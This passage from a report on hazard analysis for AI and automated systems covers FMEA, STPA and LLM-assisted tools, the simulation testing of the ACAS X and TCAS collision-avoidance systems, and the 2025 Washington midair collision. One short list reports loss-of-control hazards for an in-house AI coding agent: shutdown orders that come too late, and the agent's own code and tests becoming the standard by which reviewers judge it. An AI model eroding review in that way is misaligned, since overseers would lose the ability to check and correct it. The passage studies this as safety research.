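Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. As *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the analyst lists what each part or step is supposed to do, how it could fail, and the effects and causes of each failure. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number.

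Suppose worn brakes on the warehouse forklift score 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 4 for detection. Their risk priority number is 9 × 3 × 4 = 108. A label scanner that often misreads boxes might score 3 × 9 × 4, which is also 108. The two failures get the same priority, although only the worn brakes could kill somebody.

FMEA is good at finding parts that break, but some harms arise when nothing has broken. Suppose the sepsis model meets its accuracy specification, which allows for some missed infections. A physician who has come to rely on it sees no alarm and puts off the blood test, and a baby gets treatment too late. The physician's judgment was reasonable given the information available. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the model alone could find its performance acceptable and miss this hazard.

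A good FMEA team could still find it, for example by listing a missed alarm as a failure and thinking carefully about its effects. But going through the parts one by one does not prompt the team to ask how the physician's behaviour changes once the alarm exists, whereas STPA does, because its diagram includes the physician's mental model.

Neither method can show that harm is below a threshold. STPA does not estimate how likely a harm is, and FMEA's scores are rough rankings rather than measured rates. Testers still have to take measurements, and they can use the list to decide which ones.

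### Crossing stakeholders with misbehaviours

An analyst can also start from the people a system might affect. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this from a short description of a planned AI system. A language model suggests the stakeholders, including people who never use the system, such as a job applicant's family. The tool then builds a grid with stakeholders as rows and ways the AI could misbehave, such as rejecting a qualified applicant, as columns. For each cell, it writes a short story that puts the reader in the stakeholder's place and stops just before the harm. Crowd workers and a language model then finish the story.

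Buçinca and colleagues tried the tool on hiring, loan applications, content moderation, the monitoring of workplace messages and disease diagnosis. They used 16 kinds of misbehaviour, varying whether the error was a false positive or a false negative, whether it was repeated, whether it was extreme, and whether the story named a particular harm. Three crowd workers completed each story, and GPT-3, a language model now long outdated, completed it three times. The 98 crowd workers and the model produced 4,113 examples.

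The researchers judged only 7% of the examples meaningless. The type of harm often depended on the type of error. In content moderation, failing to catch toxic posts led to more examples of groups being demeaned, while wrongly flagging a post led to more examples of people losing jobs, money or opportunities. Whether the error was repeated made no significant difference, though the researchers suspect their wording was too subtle for people to notice.

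The crowd and the model together also covered more kinds of harm than either did alone. For disease diagnosis, the crowd averaged 8.2 kinds per stakeholder, GPT-3 averaged 7.7, and the two combined averaged 11.0. Some of that gain may be because the combined list drew on twice as many answers. An example counted as meaningful if it made sense and described a harm, even an unlikely one.

Nine specialists in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company, then reviewed the results. They found stakeholders and harms they believed they would have missed. But they disagreed about whether a team should see the tool's list before or after making its own, and noted that the hard part was now reviewing harms rather than thinking of them.

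### Automating part of STPA

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, had the same review problem when they used GPT-4o for parts of an STPA of an example chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then used the model, under human supervision, to merge the hazards into 50.

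They say they would not otherwise have anticipated, for example, that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. But they then designed safeguards for three other hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. Although they meant this only as an illustration, a hiker caught in a storm matters more than a missing dashboard, and a long list of hazards does not help if the team addresses the wrong ones.

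The later steps were more convincing. Going through the checklist, Hong and colleagues realised that nothing in their design ensured that anyone would look at the new dashboard, or keep looking after too many false alerts. They added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a person responsible for monthly check-ins with the operator. They warn against leaving the whole analysis to a language model, and fear that developers without safety training may do it superficially.

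Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, automated more of the process. Their tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the language model must either fill the slot or justify leaving it empty. In runs with models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

However, the slots cover only the control actions in the diagram, which the language model draws without a comparable checklist. If it leaves out the night-shift nurse, the tool creates no slot for anything the nurse does. The choice of model also matters. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, a strong pair of models recovered 26 of the 29 safety principles the team had written down, and a weaker pair recovered 15. The team also lists typical faults of such tools, including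 citing safety standards that do not exist and writing requirements too vague to test.

### Why teams rarely use these methods

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about STPA and FMEA. The interviewees valued the structure of both methods but expected difficulty fitting them into a fast-moving industry. An earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, with eight participants, found similar obstacles: teams had no incentive to do the work, development moved too fast, and people underestimated how much effort a robust system takes. Hong and colleagues, drawing on such studies, add that developers often lack safety expertise and need more support from managers.

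These interviews may understate the resistance. All 30 interviewees worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and they were giving first impressions of the two methods. Only two were engineers, although engineers would do much of the extra work. It is also hard for a team to claim credit for harm that hazard analysis prevented.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that companies lacking expertise can train their staff or hire specialists. Lack of time is harder to fix. In the image-generator case, one cause of unsafe control actions was that reviewers had too little time before launch, and a team under that much pressure is unlikely to spend 30 hours on STPA.

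### Can anyone show that a list is complete?

The main objection to all these methods is that an analyst cannot check harms that are missing from the list. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017) argues that existing techniques tend to ignore gaps that analysts are unaware of. A developer may learn of a gap only from an accident, as Uber did when its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

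Systematic prompts are a partial answer, because anyone can see whether an analyst has considered all four types for every control action in the diagram, and can object if a controller is missing. Rismani and colleagues claim only that the method makes omissions easier to see and challenge, since it cannot force an analyst to be exhaustive.

More varied participants should also help, but it matters who they are and how their answers are combined. The crowd workers in the AHA! study were English speakers from North America. Of those who answered the question, only 15% believed that an AI system had ever harmed them. *ECHO* (2025) describes a method in which crowd workers and a language model each choose up to two harms for a scenario. It generally keeps the harms that at least half of them chose. This is a sensible way to find widely shared concerns, but it works poorly for finding gaps because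 it can discard a harm that only one person noticed.

Comparing independent lists can even give a rough estimate of how much is missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards for the forklift, another lists 15, and 12 hazards are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards there are, the total is:

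15 / 0.6 = 25

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different hazards, so about two are still missing.

This estimate is too low if both teams have the same blind spots, which is likely if they have similar training or use the same language model. The estimate also depends on recognising when the teams have described the same hazard in different words. An early version of the tool that Tetteh and colleagues built compared lists by their labels and reported total disagreement when two models had used different names for the same controllers. Matching by shared words worked better, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than when comparing meanings. If the forklift teams recognised only 6 of their 12 shared hazards, the estimated total would double to 50.

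Past incidents elsewhere can fill some gaps. Farsight, a tool for people building AI applications, retrieves incident reports that resemble the developer's prompt. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product, based on its technical features, setting and users. These collections are also incomplete. They cannot include harms that have not happened yet, and they can miss harms to some groups. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws on comments from Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and says that it probably undercounts harms to older people, women and people who do not speak English.

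### Does one method find more than another?

The cleanest comparison is an experiment that predates the current wave of AI. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) gave 21 students three conventional software systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. They identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but needed more time, and they found the three methods about equally easy to use. The study did not test whether the extra requirements would have prevented accidents, and experienced engineers might have got different results.

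Other comparisons come from people with a stake in the outcome. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard process on an aircraft's wheel brakes, and found that STPA identified hazards the standard process had omitted, particularly in software and human behaviour. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that its extension, DeepSTPA, found hazards that ordinary STPA missed. DeepSTPA covers more of the development process and models the machine learning in finer detail, so analysts have more control actions to examine, but it also takes longer.

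The most useful recent comparison suggests that methods differ in kind as well as in number. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods to one scenario, an AI coding agent working inside the company that developed it:

- With STPA, they found that an order to shut down the agent could come too late because of slow monitoring or slow decisions.
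- With a method for analysing early plans, they found that companies' published safety frameworks named someone who could expand the agent's use but nobody who could cut it back.
- With a method that models ordinary variation in people's work, they found that code and tests written by the agent could gradually become the standard by which reviewers judge its next piece of code. No safeguard has to fail for this to happen.

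This is a good argument for using more than one method. But the researchers chose these three partly because they expected them to complement each other, so some of the difference comes from that choice. They also worked from public documents and had not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have produced different lists from the same material.

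More generally, most existing approaches to assessing AI systems lack evidence that they are usable or effective, according to Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They tested their own framework for outside assessors on two real systems and interviewed six experts, and call the results early evidence.

A more direct test would compare a list with the harms that later occur. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests doing this over a system's lifetime, but notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead. The developer of an AI system would have to keep the original list and record incidents and every update for years. Without a record of updates, nobody could tell whether the analysts had overlooked a hazard or a later change had created it.

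## Aircraft collision avoidance, tested on millions of simulated encounters

Hazard analysis gives an assessor a list of possible harms but not their frequency. Aviation has long measured how often one harm occurs, a collision between two aircraft in flight. Large airliners worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and alerts the pilots when one becomes a threat. It is a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a successor, ACAS X, and its developers compared the two systems on millions of simulated encounters.

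Both systems issue two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory warns the pilots that another aircraft may be a threat. They should look for it, but they must not manoeuvre on the basis of the advisory alone. A resolution advisory gives them a vertical manoeuvre, such as "climb", "descend" or "level off", which they must normally follow at once. On most aircraft the software cannot carry out the manoeuvre, so the human-AI system consists of two crews and their equipment, which together have less than a minute to act.

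TCAS uses a large collection of hand-written rules. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*, say that its latest version took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. With ACAS X, developers decide how bad each outcome is instead of writing the rules, and a computer works out the advice.

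### Choosing an advisory by expected cost

The developers assign a penalty to each event they want to avoid, very large for a near collision and small for an alert. They also supply probabilistic models of how aircraft move and how pilots respond. The computer then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 500 feet per minute towards the altitude of another. A near collision costs 10,000 points and any alert costs 10. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

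| Action | Chance of a near collision | Cost of the alert | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No alert | 2% | 0 | 200 |
| "Level off" | 0.3% | 10 | 40 |
| "Climb" | 0.1% | 10 | 20 |

The best action is "climb". If the chance of a near collision without an alert were only 0.05%, the penalty for doing nothing would be 5 points, lower than for any alert, so the pilots would hear nothing.

The real calculation covers a series of decisions, because the system can choose again every second. Waiting is often sensible, since many threats go away without any action. To account for this, the computer starts at the end of an encounter, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. At each earlier moment it finds the action with the lowest expected cost, assuming the best choices afterwards. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) describes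 the use of this technique, called dynamic programming, as a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns to maximise a reward.

The developers do all this on the ground and store the answers in a large table. In flight, the system estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second and looks up the advice. Its sensors are imperfect, so it uses a set of possible positions and speeds, each with a weight, instead of a single best guess.

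The advice is optimal only for the models and costs that people supplied. If pilots respond more slowly than in the model, or if the costs do not reflect what pilots and controllers need, the computer will optimise for the wrong thing.

### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

Developers measure harm by counting near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time. Most of these events would not be collisions, but the aircraft are so close that only luck prevents one.

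The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which here compares the probability of a near mid-air collision with and without the system. Holland and colleagues divide the near mid-air collisions that still occur with the system into unresolved ones, which would also have happened without it, and induced ones, which happen only because of it. For example, an advisory can induce one by sending an aircraft towards another that it would have missed.

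| Risk ratio | Unresolved | Induced | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS | 1.90% | 1.62% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X | 0.67% | 0.81% | 1.48% |

(The two TCAS parts add up to 3.52%, slightly less than the published total.)

In a set of encounters that would produce 10,000 near mid-air collisions if no aircraft had a collision avoidance system, 67 of them would still happen with ACAS X and 81 new ones would appear, for a total of 148. The risk ratio is therefore 148/10,000, or 1.48%. The ratio for TCAS is 3.60%, so the risk with ACAS X is lower by (3.60 − 1.48)/3.60, or 59%.

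More than half of the events that remain with ACAS X are induced. The people on board the aircraft in those events would have been safer without the system, even though it greatly reduces the danger overall. A risk ratio alone would not show this, because it would be the same if all 148 events were unresolved. Holland and colleagues say that analysts usually give induced events more attention than unresolved ones.

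### Nine months of radar, millions of encounters

Real near collisions are too rare to test a new system on, so the developers used an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how aircraft approach each other. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built it from nine months of radar recordings of US airspace. The model describes how likely different speeds, climb rates, turns and altitudes are, and how they are related. A computer can use it to generate realistic new encounters.

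Most encounters drawn in this way would be harmless and would reveal little about safety. The developers therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, and weight the results to correct for this. If a type of encounter makes up half of the simulated set but only one in 1,000 real encounters, each example gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or one five-hundredth. Londner and Moss (2017) used 3,976,080 weighted encounters in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*.

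An alert is usually justified in the dangerous encounters, so to test for unnecessary alerts, Holland and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, recorded by radar around busy US airports. More than 80% of such alerts occur during normal operations. About half occur when two aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically with at least one flying by visual rules, which is a normal procedure in the United States.

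With millions of runs, the results depend much more on the assumptions than on chance. The rule of three limits what a few thousand clean trials can prove, but it matters little at this scale. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) gives a risk ratio of about 0.28% for ACAS X and 0.8% for TCAS, based on 1.5 million encounters in which both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. ACAS X was again the safer system, but both figures are less than a quarter of those from 2013, so a risk ratio means little without the assumptions behind it.

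### Nine versions in fifteen months

Holland and colleagues required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS, the existing system, on every measure of safety, disruption to normal traffic, and acceptability to pilots. Over fifteen months, the team produced nine versions of the logic. After each one, they simulated both systems on the same encounters, ranked the weaknesses they found, and changed the penalties in the logic to address the most important ones.

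One weakness of the first three versions of ACAS X was that they issued more disruptive alerts than TCAS, though fewer alerts overall. Disruptive alerts order a climb or a descent, which takes an aircraft off its planned path. Alerts to level off are usually less disruptive, because the pilots often intend to level off anyway.

The invented example above shows how this can happen. "Climb" and "level off" cost the same 10 points there, so the computer picks "climb" for a small gain in safety. The developers raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that depended on the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Suppose this new cost is 2 points for every 100 feet per minute. The aircraft is descending at 500 feet per minute, so levelling off changes its vertical speed by 500 and adds 10 points. Climbing at 1,500 feet per minute changes it by 2,000 and adds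 40. The expected costs are now:

- "Level off": 10 + 10 + 30 = 50
- "Climb": 10 + 40 + 10 = 60

The computer now chooses "level off", but the chance of a near collision in this encounter has tripled, from 0.1% to 0.3%. A change that makes alerts more comfortable can make them less safe, so the team had to measure safety again after every change.

In the retests, level-offs and purely preventive alerts replaced many climbs and descents over the next six versions. The last version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. All nine versions had a substantially lower risk ratio than TCAS, but Holland and colleagues publish the ratio only for the last one, so readers cannot tell whether making the alerts less disruptive reduced safety from one version to the next.

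The paper says all alerts fell by 59% in its abstract and summary table, but by 50% in its results. The 59% figure fits its breakdown better, since alerts fell by 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets, all more than 50%. A later European validation study that Stroeve cites also found a fall of about 60%.

Another problem was reversals, where the system tells a pilot to climb and then to descend, or vice versa. The first version produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to prevent the near collision. The team increased the penalty for a reversal and made it infinite for any second reversal, which amounts to a ban. The last version produced about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

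ACAS X did not quite meet the threshold on every measure. It strengthened its advice during an encounter 6% more often than TCAS. Holland and colleagues explain that ACAS X starts with the gentlest advice that should be safe and strengthens it only if necessary, whereas TCAS often starts with a strong order and then weakens it. This is a reasonable trade, but the team explained the missed target after seeing the result. The thresholds would have been clearer if the team had said beforehand which measures it could trade against each other.

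### How often pilots follow the advice

The standard simulations assume that a pilot responds to the first resolution advisory after five seconds and then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g. Real pilots often respond differently. Londner and Moss examined 80,955 radar recordings of encounters around large US airports from 2008 to 2016 in which the first TCAS advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a response if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. By that definition, pilots responded in 56% of cases.

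Pilots may have had good reasons for not following the other 44%. US rules allow a crew not to follow an advisory when they can clearly see the other aircraft and keep a safe distance, or when they believe following it would be dangerous. Most of the recorded encounters were relatively safe. The figure also leaves out level-offs and preventive alerts, and initial orders to climb or descend made up only about 31% of the recorded encounters.

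European figures are higher. Stroeve cites a study of 1,176 advisories in which pilots did not respond, or moved the wrong way, in 10% of all cases and 27% of cases with an order to climb or descend. In another 31% of cases, the response was too weak. A survey of 3,800 pilots produced an estimate that pilots do not follow about 11% of advisories. The most common reason they gave was that they could see the other aircraft.

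Londner and Moss also looked for what predicts a response. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which others, with probabilities attached. Five variables mattered directly:

- **Opposite direction:** Pilots responded only 29% of the time when the advisory told them to reverse their current climb or descent.
- **Parallel runways:** They responded in 45% of encounters during approaches to parallel runways, compared with 62% elsewhere. Pilots on such approaches can often see each other, and a climb would usually mean abandoning the landing.
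- **Climb or descend:** They followed 44% of orders to climb and 77% of orders to descend.
- **Distance:** They responded less often when the other aircraft was closer, perhaps because they were more likely to see it.
- **Vertical speed:** The aircraft's speed up or down had a weaker effect, which may come from the way the study defined a response.

When an advisory during a parallel approach also opposed the aircraft's current movement, pilots responded only 7% of the time.

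These differences make an average response rate misleading. Londner and Moss first simulated TCAS with a 66% response rate for every initial climb or descent order. They then gave each encounter its own response probability, keeping the average at 66%. The risk ratio was higher in the second simulation, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where a response would have helped most.

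An invented example shows why. Half of the encounters are mild, and a pilot's response reduces the chance of a near collision from 10% to 5%. In the severe half, a response reduces that chance from 50% to zero. Pilots respond in 90% of the mild encounters but only 42% of the severe ones, an average of 66%. The true overall risk is about 17%, but a simulation that applied the 66% average to every encounter would put it at about 12%.

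### What non-response does to the risk ratio

Validation studies usually allow for non-response with a weighted average. They simulate every encounter once with both crews following the advice and once with one crew ignoring it. If *R* is the probability that the crew responds, the estimated risk is:

*R* × (risk when both respond) + (1 − *R*) × (risk when only one responds)

Stroeve's simulations supply numbers for this. One set contains encounters in which aircraft turn and also change their vertical speed, the hardest kind in the study. All of them would end in a near mid-air collision without a system, so the share that still does is the risk ratio for unresolved events. With both crews responding, it is 0.343% for ACAS X. With only one crew responding, it is 3.98%. At a response rate of 90%, the weighted average is:

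0.9 × 0.343% + 0.1 × 3.98% = 0.71%

Ignoring one advisory in ten doubles the risk with ACAS X. The same calculation for TCAS gives 0.69%, so ACAS X also loses the small advantage it had when every crew responded. In this set of encounters, ACAS X has a lower risk than TCAS only if crews respond more than about 93% of the time.

The formula has a gap, as Stroeve points out: it leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. If each crew responds 90% of the time, independently of the other, both respond in 81% of encounters, exactly one responds in 18%, and neither does in 1%. When neither responds, the system cannot help. Adding these cases almost triples the estimate:

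0.81 × 0.343% + 0.18 × 3.98% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.99%

| Risk ratio, encounters with turns and vertical changes | TCAS | ACAS X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both crews respond | 0.39% | 0.34% |
| Only one crew responds | 3.33% | 3.98% |
| Usual weighted average, 90% response | 0.69% | 0.71% |
| Weighted average including no response from either crew | 1.92% | 1.99% |
| Stroeve's simulation with 90% response | 1.95% | 2.11% |

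The fuller sum is close to the results of Stroeve's simulation, which also varied the timing of each response. Half of the total comes from the 1% of encounters in which neither crew acts.

With a response rate of 56%, neither crew would respond in 19% of encounters (0.44 × 0.44), so the risk ratio could not be below 19%. This limit is surely too pessimistic for dangerous encounters, since the 56% comes mainly from safe ones. But nobody can observe enough dangerous encounters to know the response rate in them.

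The risk also depends heavily on whether a crew that ignores the first advisory reconsiders. In Stroeve's simulations, the risk across the different kinds of encounter was between 1.0% and 2.1% for crews that stuck to their first decision, and between 0.1% and 0.9% for crews that usually responded when the advice changed. European radar data suggest that pilots follow later advisories more often than initial ones, so the second group may be more realistic.

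In these simulations, pilots' failure to respond had a much larger effect than the choice between TCAS and ACAS X. Yet the designers of ACAS X concentrated on tracking and advice, and largely kept the cockpit interface of TCAS. Some Airbus aircraft can follow resolution advisories automatically, which addresses non-response more directly. But induced events show that the advice is sometimes wrong, and an automatic response would not help in those cases.

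### Adding sensor errors and uneven responses

Conventional validation runs each encounter once, with fixed behaviour, and adds altitude measurement errors to the result afterwards. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2019) argue against this in *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)*, because a sensor error can also change the collision avoidance system's advice. A slightly different altitude reading may change which advice the system gives and when, so that the two aircraft follow different paths.

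Stroeve's 2023 study used the tool to test this on eight sets of 50,000 generated encounters. It ran each encounter 20 times, with new sensor errors each time and, in some tests, new pilot responses. In one encounter, only one crew responded, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically in one run and 53 feet apart in another. The planned flight paths were identical, but small sensor errors made TCAS order a climb in the first run and a faster descent in the second.

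Conventional estimates of the risk were often too low. In the sets of encounters with turns or vertical changes, they were 5% to 8% below the full simulation's estimates for TCAS and 9% to 39% below them for ACAS X. Variation in how quickly and strongly pilots responded also raised the risk, even when they always responded. For ACAS X in encounters with turns only, the risk rose sixfold, though from only about 1 in 20,000.

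Stroeve suggests that the newer system suffers more because its developers may have used the conventional estimates to help tune it, and so fitted it to conditions with too little error. The hand-written rules of TCAS are cruder but were never optimised so closely for one kind of test. The study does not prove this explanation, but any team that repeatedly improves a system against the same simulation risks fitting it to the simulation's simplifications as well as to the task.

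The results show that conventional validation can favour one system over another, but they do not settle which system is better overall. The study used a development version of ACAS X, only one altitude, and encounters that were not representative of any real airspace. ACAS X also had the lower risk in most of the sets when both crews responded in the standard way.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

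Random simulation is inefficient for finding rare failures because nearly all the computing time goes to encounters that end safely. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures deliberately. Lee and colleagues used it on a prototype of ACAS X to find the most likely sequence of events that would end in a near mid-air collision.

Each simulated second involves random choices, such as whether a pilot starts to turn. The search program controls these choices. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 give 0.1, while 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.009. If both sequences end in a near collision, the program scores the first higher. It gives a large penalty to sequences that end safely, but a smaller one if the aircraft came close, which guides the search towards danger even before it has found a failure.

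The program builds a tree of possible sequences and spends most of its time on the promising branches, while still trying new ones. With the same computing time, it found many more near mid-air collisions than random simulation did.

It found one in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters it searched. This is not a failure rate, because the program was steering every encounter towards disaster. The useful result is the list of ways in which ACAS X could fail:

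- The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the order to climb came into effect when the aircraft was already below the other.
- One aircraft turned sharply, which left less time than the system had expected.
- A pilot first accelerated against the advice and only then followed it.
- Two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes, and one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other just before they passed.

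Nearly every failure required several of these factors at once. In all the simulations, the sensors were perfect and the pilots eventually followed instructions, so the list contains no failures caused by sensor errors or by pilots ignoring instructions. Lee and colleagues also think the sudden manoeuvres are less likely in reality, because a traffic advisory would normally warn the pilots first.

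The search found near collisions in 25% of encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three, each aircraft could receive conflicting messages from the other two. In one deadlock, all three received advice to follow the same climb rate and flew towards each other without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS. The search found the problem without using that knowledge, which is good evidence that the search works.

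### Proving that an advisory is safe

A formal proof can show, within its assumptions, that no failure remains, which neither kind of simulation can do. Lee and colleagues mention two approaches that other researchers had applied to ACAS X. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking, in which a program goes through every state of a model and calculates the probability of a bad outcome. Jeannin and colleagues used an automated theorem prover, which derives a conclusion about every possible case from a set of equations and assumptions.

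A small example shows what a proof of this kind can offer. Two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one receives an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Assume that the other stays level and that the pilot behaves exactly as in the standard model:

1. For 5 seconds nothing happens.
2. The aircraft then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. It reaches 25 feet per second after 25/8, or 3.1, seconds and has climbed 25²/(2 × 8), or 39, feet.
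3. It needs another 61 feet to be 100 feet above the other aircraft, which takes 61/25, or 2.4, seconds.

The total is about 10.6 seconds. If the order comes at least that long before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, no near mid-air collision can occur. This calculation covers every forward speed and every angle of approach, which no simulation could do.

But if the pilot takes eight seconds to respond instead of five, the aircraft has climbed less than 30 feet by the same moment, and the guarantee no longer holds. It also fails if the other aircraft starts to climb. In both cases the proof is still correct, but the encounter doesn't meet its assumptions.

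Proofs about the real system are much harder because it has many internal variables. According to Lee and colleagues, formal methods generally have to use approximate versions of ACAS X, whereas their own search used the official prototype software. A proof can therefore miss a fault that exists only in the full system, and a search may never reach a fault that is there. Using both reduces the chance of missing a fault, but neither replaces evidence about how pilots behave.

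### The Washington collision of January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died, although the jet's TCAS worked as designed.

The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), a presentation for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. They never received a resolution advisory, because TCAS does not issue one to a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground, or to a climbing aircraft below 1,100 feet. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. TCAS's designers set these limits as a compromise to reduce nuisance alerts, which would otherwise be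 common near airports. The crew were therefore expected to look for traffic, at night, but were not permitted to manoeuvre on the basis of the traffic advisory alone.

Other safeguards also depended on people seeing each other. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the helicopter crew had twice said they had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, which the controller approved. One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, with up to 12 aircraft on the frequency, although enough staff were available to split the job. About 20 seconds before the collision, after an automatic conflict alert, the controller asked the helicopter crew again whether they could see the jet. The controller then told them to pass behind it, but a radio transmission from the helicopter blocked the key words.

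As with the Patriot missile system, there were warning signs before anyone died in the collision. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the FAA had designed a helicopter route directly beneath an approach path without enough protection against collisions. The FAA also had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport, but did not analyse them well enough or act in time.

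A system can have a low average risk ratio despite a gap like this. If one in 100 dangerous encounters happened where the system could give no effective advice, those encounters would add one percentage point to the ratio. A ratio of 1.48% would rise to about 2.5%, still better than the 3.60% for TCAS in the 2013 tests. But the added risk would fall entirely on people flying low near airports, and an average for the whole airspace would not show that.

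The investigators simulated the accident with different equipment:

- **ACAS X on the jet:** The traffic advisory would have come 8 seconds earlier. There would still have been no resolution advisory, because ACAS X has the same altitude limits as TCAS.
- **ACAS X with a lower limit:** When the investigators lowered the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%.
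- **ACAS Xr on the helicopter:** This version for helicopters is still under development. It reduced the risk by more than 50%, with no change to the limits on the jet.

The NTSB (2026) also simulated a cockpit display that uses ADS-B In, which receives the satellite-based positions that most aircraft already broadcast. The jet's crew would have heard a first alert 59 seconds before the collision and a second alert 24 seconds later, each giving the helicopter's direction and distance.

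The FAA needs to weigh the 90% figure against the additional nuisance alerts that a 300-foot limit would cause at busy airports. The altitude limits exist because of these alerts, and a simulation of one accident cannot show how many more there would be. Pilots who get frequent false alarms during landing may also respond to alerts less often, which would reduce the benefit. The developers of ACAS X already have a method for making this comparison, since they measured safety and unnecessary alerts separately after each change in 2013.

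In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to evaluate whether it could safely lower the limits in ACAS X and, if so, to require the change on all aircraft that must carry a collision avoidance system. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing airliners, ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once a standard exists, and ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast their positions. Other recommendations concerned the helicopter routes, because a collision avoidance system is meant to be the last safeguard.

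A bill then before Congress, the ALERT Act, would have required less. The NTSB objected that the bill as introduced would make the FAA study lower altitude limits but would only require a committee to consider the results when drafting its advice. The bill also did not apply the ADS-B In requirement to many aircraft in part of the airspace, and it called for equipment "capable" of receiving the signals, which is weaker than requiring pilots to have it working. The NTSB had been calling for ADS-B In since 2008.

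## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. Unlike the developers of ACAS X, who looked for failures in simulated airspace, Uber was looking for some failures on public roads, so safety depended heavily on the operator.

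### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and camera footage. The road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the limit. Herzberg was crossing from the central strip, on the car's left, away from any crosswalk.

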